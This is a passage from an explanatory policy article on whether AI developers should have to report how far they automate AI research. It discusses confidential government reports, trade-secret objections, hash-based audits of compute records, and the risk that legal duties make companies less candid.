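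The US government has required confidential reports before. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Toner and colleagues mention the act as one way to require reports on research automation, and suggest giving the government detailed figures and the public a more general account.

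Confidential reports don't directly help journalists or investors, but they make a lie harder to sustain. A false statement to a regulator is a serious matter, and more people outside the company will know what it claimed. An official who has seen the figures may also react if the company says something different in public.

### Trade secrets and lawyers

Developers can reasonably object that detailed figures would help their rivals. How much a company invests in a new kind of training might reveal that the method works. This argument is strong against publishing the database but weak against publishing a few percentages. Lifland thinks public release matters less than verification, so a company could show its records to an auditor and publish very little.

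Inspectors may even be able to check records without reading most of them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that captures evidence of what a company's chips are doing. The company keeps the evidence and gives inspectors only a hash of each record, a short code that would no longer match if the record were altered. Inspectors later choose some records at random, and the company enters them into a secure computer that both sides trust. The computer compares the records with the codes and produces an answer in a format agreed in advance. The inspectors would learn, for example, whether a job matched the company's description, but not how its training method worked.

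The other main objection is that legal duties could make companies less candid. Some participants at the CSET workshop who had worked in government praised developers' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict requirements could give legal teams more control over what a company says and lock in measures that soon go out of date. They suggest that officials also use informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships.

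Disclosure rules could plausibly make companies less candid, and Anthropic's "may imminently" looks like wording a lawyer would approve. But informal candour mainly helps the officials who hear it, and a company can stop being candid once the facts become embarrassing. Lawyers also have less room to soften a number than a paragraph. A law could require one or two audited figures, such as the share of research compute that agents use, and set a date on which legislators must reconsider the definition. Companies could still discuss everything else informally.
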